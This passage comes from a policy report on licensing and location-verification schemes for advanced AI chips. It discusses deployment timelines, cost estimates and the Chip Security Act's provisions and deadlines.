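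Owners also need protection from the issuer's mistakes. *Resourced Authority* recommends a pause and review with due process instead of an instant kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft Chip Security Act would prohibit features that disable chips without due process. Weekly licences already give an owner at least three and a half days to appeal. The issuer could keep granting short licences until the appeal ended, except for chips that inspectors couldn't find.

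As a stronger safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips always allow some work without approval. Small clusters could run anything, and large ones could always run certain models the authorities had once approved. This guarantee, which they compare to a bill of rights, would stop a government from cutting off an opponent completely, but they expect it to be very difficult to include in early versions.

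None of this protects people from a government that controls both the issuer and the courts. Ansari warns that large AI companies could influence the issuer to keep out competitors, and that governments could use the issuer to suppress academic or open-source research. The United States would also hold most of the power, which gives importing countries good reason to resist. An American issuer could stop their data centres within days, whereas international nuclear inspectors work with the consent of member states and can't shut down a country's reactors remotely.

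They may also look for other chips. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compares licensing to the digital locks on films and music, and points out that it offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it. A cloud company might accept licensing to get chips that it otherwise couldn't import. But if it can already buy chips that don't need a licence, it has little reason to risk being cut off.

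## Planning the schedule from design decision to licensed fleet

Licensing does little to restrict owners while they can get the same computing power from chips that don't need a licence. A schedule therefore has to include the time for older chips to become obsolete as well as the time to build licence checks into new ones.

### When unlicensed chips would stop mattering

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware change to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. To estimate how long older chips would remain useful after that, they use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It suggests that chips stay useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches.

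| | Fastest case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| Add the change to all leading designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Wait for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |
| Finish, if work starts in December 2026 | Mid-2030 | Late 2034 |

The estimated time runs from when the manufacturer begins active work, and no manufacturer has announced starting. If work had begun when Petrie and Aarne published the estimate in April 2025, the fastest case would have ended around the end of 2028. They wanted their hardware ready by 2027, in time for the huge data centres companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030, because developers may keep using that equipment after 2030. Built-in licensing will now be ready too late for most of those data centres.

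One year is probably too short for a change to the main die. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but some sources say a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. Petrie separately estimated that new licensing hardware would take two to four years.

Nvidia's release pace makes the schedule less flexible. Its last three data-centre architectures, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, came out in 2022, 2024 and 2026. If it keeps that pace, the next two will arrive in 2028 and 2030. A three-year project that started now would miss the 2028 chip and go into the 2030 one. If the project ran a few months late, it might wait until 2032, unless the check could go into one of the smaller updates that Nvidia releases between architectures. With a launch in 2030, older chips would stop mattering at the frontier in about 2033 or 2034, towards the slow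 end of the range.

The wait also depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Suppose the total grows by a factor of g each year, every chip sold after the launch needs a licence, and owners keep all their old chips. After t years, the unlicensed share of the total is

1 ÷ g^t

| Yearly growth in computing power | Unlicensed share after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
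| 1.5 times | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.3 times | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 times | 11% | 4% | 1% |

The middle row is close to Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate of growth in Nvidia's installed computing power. Petrie and Aarne warn that slower growth would lengthen the wait. They are unsure the trend can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Licensed chips would arrive around then, so a planner should take the top row seriously.

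If owners had 10 million unlicensed accelerators at the launch, Petrie's limit of 10,000 would be one in a thousand of them. Many would wear out within a few years, but better algorithms would make the rest more useful. So by the end of this schedule, a leading developer would need licensed chips, but a secret project could probably still collect 10,000 unlicensed ones.

### Starting with firmware

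A manufacturer could begin with firmware licensing and move the check into silicon when the new design is ready. Petrie estimates that the firmware version would take six months, so Nvidia could have it by mid-2027 if it started now. It would mostly restrict cooperative owners, since firmware relies on the security already in the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining it with audits, so that an owner gets the next licence only after auditors receive evidence that the chips followed the rules.

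Starting early with firmware licensing would also reduce stockpiling of unrestricted chips. If a government announced in 2027 that all new chips would need a licence from 2030, buyers would have three years to stockpile chips that run without one. If firmware licensing were already in place, the chips they bought in those years would at least have a weak lock.

The issuer could use one licence format for both stages. With the batch signing described earlier, a chip with firmware licensing would have a batch of one, and a chip with security blocks might have a batch of 10,000. The issuer should use hash-based signatures from the start. Firmware could switch to them later, but starting early would give the issuer years of practice before the method became permanent.

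| Part of the scheme | Firmware stage | New silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's staff, owner records and inspections | The issuer sets them up | They carry over |
| Data centres' renewal software | Handles one licence per chip | Carries over, but has to handle thousands of nonces per chip |
| Licence format | A batch of one | The same format with a larger batch |
| Issuer's public key | An update can replace it | A new key, permanent once it is in the masks |
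| Meter and signature checker | An update can repair them | Engineers have to build and prove them again |
| Evidence about attacks | Mostly concerns firmware flaws | Says little about circuit editing or execution bypass |

The new silicon should have its own issuer key. By 2030, staff would have been using the firmware key for three years, possibly with weaker precautions, and if the new chips used the same key, anyone who had stolen a copy could unlock them too. Each licence should also state which kind of chip it is for, so that nobody can use a firmware licence on a security block.

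Because the issuer's public key goes into the masks, the issuer has to exist before the foundry makes them. For a 2030 chip, governments would probably have to agree by 2029 on who will hold the private keys. For an international scheme, reaching that agreement could easily take longer than the engineering. To save time, a manufacturer could generate the keys itself and hand them over later, but other parties would have to trust that it hadn't kept a copy.

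### Chips outside the scheme

A common objection is that licensing one company's new chips would push buyers towards its competitors' chips. Within the United States and allied countries, a law could prevent this by applying the same rule to Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own accelerators. A shift to Chinese chips would be harder to prevent, because Chinese designers have no reason to accept an American licence issuer.

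How much this matters depends on how good the Chinese chips are. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that wants tighter controls, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap will widen to seventeen times by 2027. McGuire's forecast may be wrong, and a buyer with enough electricity and chips can make up for a lot of the difference by using more of the Chinese ones. But while the gap is anywhere near that size, a licensed American chip should be attractive to countries that can't otherwise get one.

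Smuggling figures support this. FDD Action cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, more than three times Petrie's limit. Buyers would be unlikely to turn to smugglers if domestic chips were good enough.

If Chinese chips caught up, American export licences would lose most of their effect on China. An agreement between the two countries to limit AI development could still use licensing, but only if China's accelerators had locks too. Petrie and Aarne think added parts may be especially useful here, because a country that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips will be using other accelerators that also need locks, possibly at short notice.

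### Who would pay, and why a designer might agree

The designer would pay first and then try to pass the cost on to customers. Petrie and Aarne's guess that customers would normally accept 1% to 2% in extra cost comes to $300 to $600 on a $30,000 accelerator. A rough budget for distributed security blocks, spread over a million chips, might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
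| Engineering | 200 engineers for three years at $400,000 a year each | $240 |
| Silicon area | 1% of a die that costs $300 to make | $3 |
| Ten issuer keys | Nine extra masks at $500,000 each | $4.50 |
| Chips destroyed for inspection | 299 chips | $9 |
| Lost speed | 1% of the chip's value | $300 |
| Total | | About $557 |

Most of these inputs are guesses, and the budget leaves out secure enclosures and the microscope work. The loss of speed seems to add far more to the total than the area of the blocks does. If the blocks slowed the chip by 3% instead of 1%, the total would slightly more than double, to about $1,157, and customers would probably accept that cost only if the law required it. This is another reason to measure the slowdown on an open GPU design before committing to the full project.

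Governments would pay for the issuer. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a proposed law on tracking exported chips would cost the federal government $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money. Licensing would cost more because the issuer would also need guarded signing sites and staff available at all hours, but the total would probably be very small compared with the value of the chips.

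A designer's best commercial reason to agree is access to markets that export controls would otherwise close. The original U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that security mechanisms could allow more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. In the budget above, licensing a million chips costs about $557 million. If each additional sale earned the designer $15,000, about 37,000 additional sales would cover that cost.

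The additional sales would probably have to come from countries other than China. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it had technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied having such a back door, but an openly declared lock would confirm the regulators' fears.

Theft protection is a weaker reason to add licensing. A data centre might want its chips to stop working if stolen, and an insurer might charge it less. But the designer earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it, so an effective lock could reduce its sales. Intel's customers also disliked a much milder lock. A legal mandate therefore seems the most likely way to get licensing into every leading design, because no designer would then lose customers to a competitor whose chips had no lock.

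### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing a mandate on chip location, but it would not require licences to run the chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

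In July, the Senate's managers of the defence bill took up the Chip Security Act and two related bills. One of the related bills, the MATCH Act, would make it harder for China to get chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). The other, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

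On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, agreed to add all three bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that criticism from both parties of Nvidia's former chief executive had pushed lawmakers to back the package, which was not yet law.

A detailed version of the Chip Security Act is in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga offered for the House's defence bill in June. The final wording may differ. If the June text became law in late December 2026, the Commerce Department would have these deadlines:

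| Time after enactment | Date | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Tell Congress which security mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Require a mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them |
| 2 years | December 2028 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are necessary |
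| Up to 4 years | December 2030 | Decide whether to require the stronger mechanisms |

The mechanism required after one year could be a regular inspection, a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, or an electronic location check, so it doesn't have to be in the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the first deadline for a mechanism was originally 180 days. Rehman also criticises the word "periodic" for inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The criticism is fair, although Commerce could make the visits unannounced.

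The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area.) Nor does it direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. An offline licence that halts the chip hinders its functionality, and designing licensing into the chip changes the hardware.

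FDD Action describes the March version as ensuring that security mechanisms don't affect what chips can do. The June wording is weaker, because a law that doesn't direct Commerce to require a lock doesn't necessarily forbid one, and the text leaves Commerce's other export-control enforcement powers intact. But if Commerce tried to impose kill switches on this basis, it could expect a lawsuit, and a chip designer would be unwise to start a four-year project in anticipation of such a requirement. An earlier draft was more open to the idea. According to CSIS, it postponed performance throttling until after a feasibility study and didn't single out kill switches.

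The assessment due after two years could still be useful for licensing. Commerce would have to study ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, including their effect on performance, and estimate what it would cost to defeat those protections at scale. That estimate is relevant to a lock meant to protect 10,000 chips, and Commerce would have access to the manufacturers when making it.

A licensing scheme that copied the law's scope would have two large gaps. The law wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy unlocked ones there. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and enough foreign chips were available without them. The waiver is a sensible response to the objection about Chinese chips, but it would weaken the mandate just as those chips caught up.

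### Location checks as the nearer option

The usual electronic location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its identity key and returns. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without giving another device the chip's key.

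This method needs only software or firmware on chips that already have an identity key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated it on H100s, and Reuters reports that Google already tracks its own AI chips. The method could therefore be in wide use years before the first accelerator with built-in licensing.

The chip industry is more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the industry's trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect, and objects that nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. The fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location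 verification "technically feasible to develop".

Foster says Nvidia went further in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. He said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. The account is plausible, given the H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, but it is one side's memory of a private conversation. It also concerns tracking, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia thinks designed-in licensing is feasible.

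A location check can show that a chip is missing, but it can't stop the chip from working, as an expired licence can. An issuer could combine the two by renewing a licence only if the chip had recently passed a location check. This would have exposed the Malaysian shell company once its chips failed to respond from Malaysia, without an inspector having to find the empty racks. For a data centre with no internet connection, the issuer would have to rely on inspections instead.

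According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go beyond tracking and require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. He made a similar proposal in 2025, but the Chip Security Act didn't adopt it. If the new bill requires a licence check only when a chip connects to a network, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. To close that gap, Congress would have to require the chip to check its own licence.
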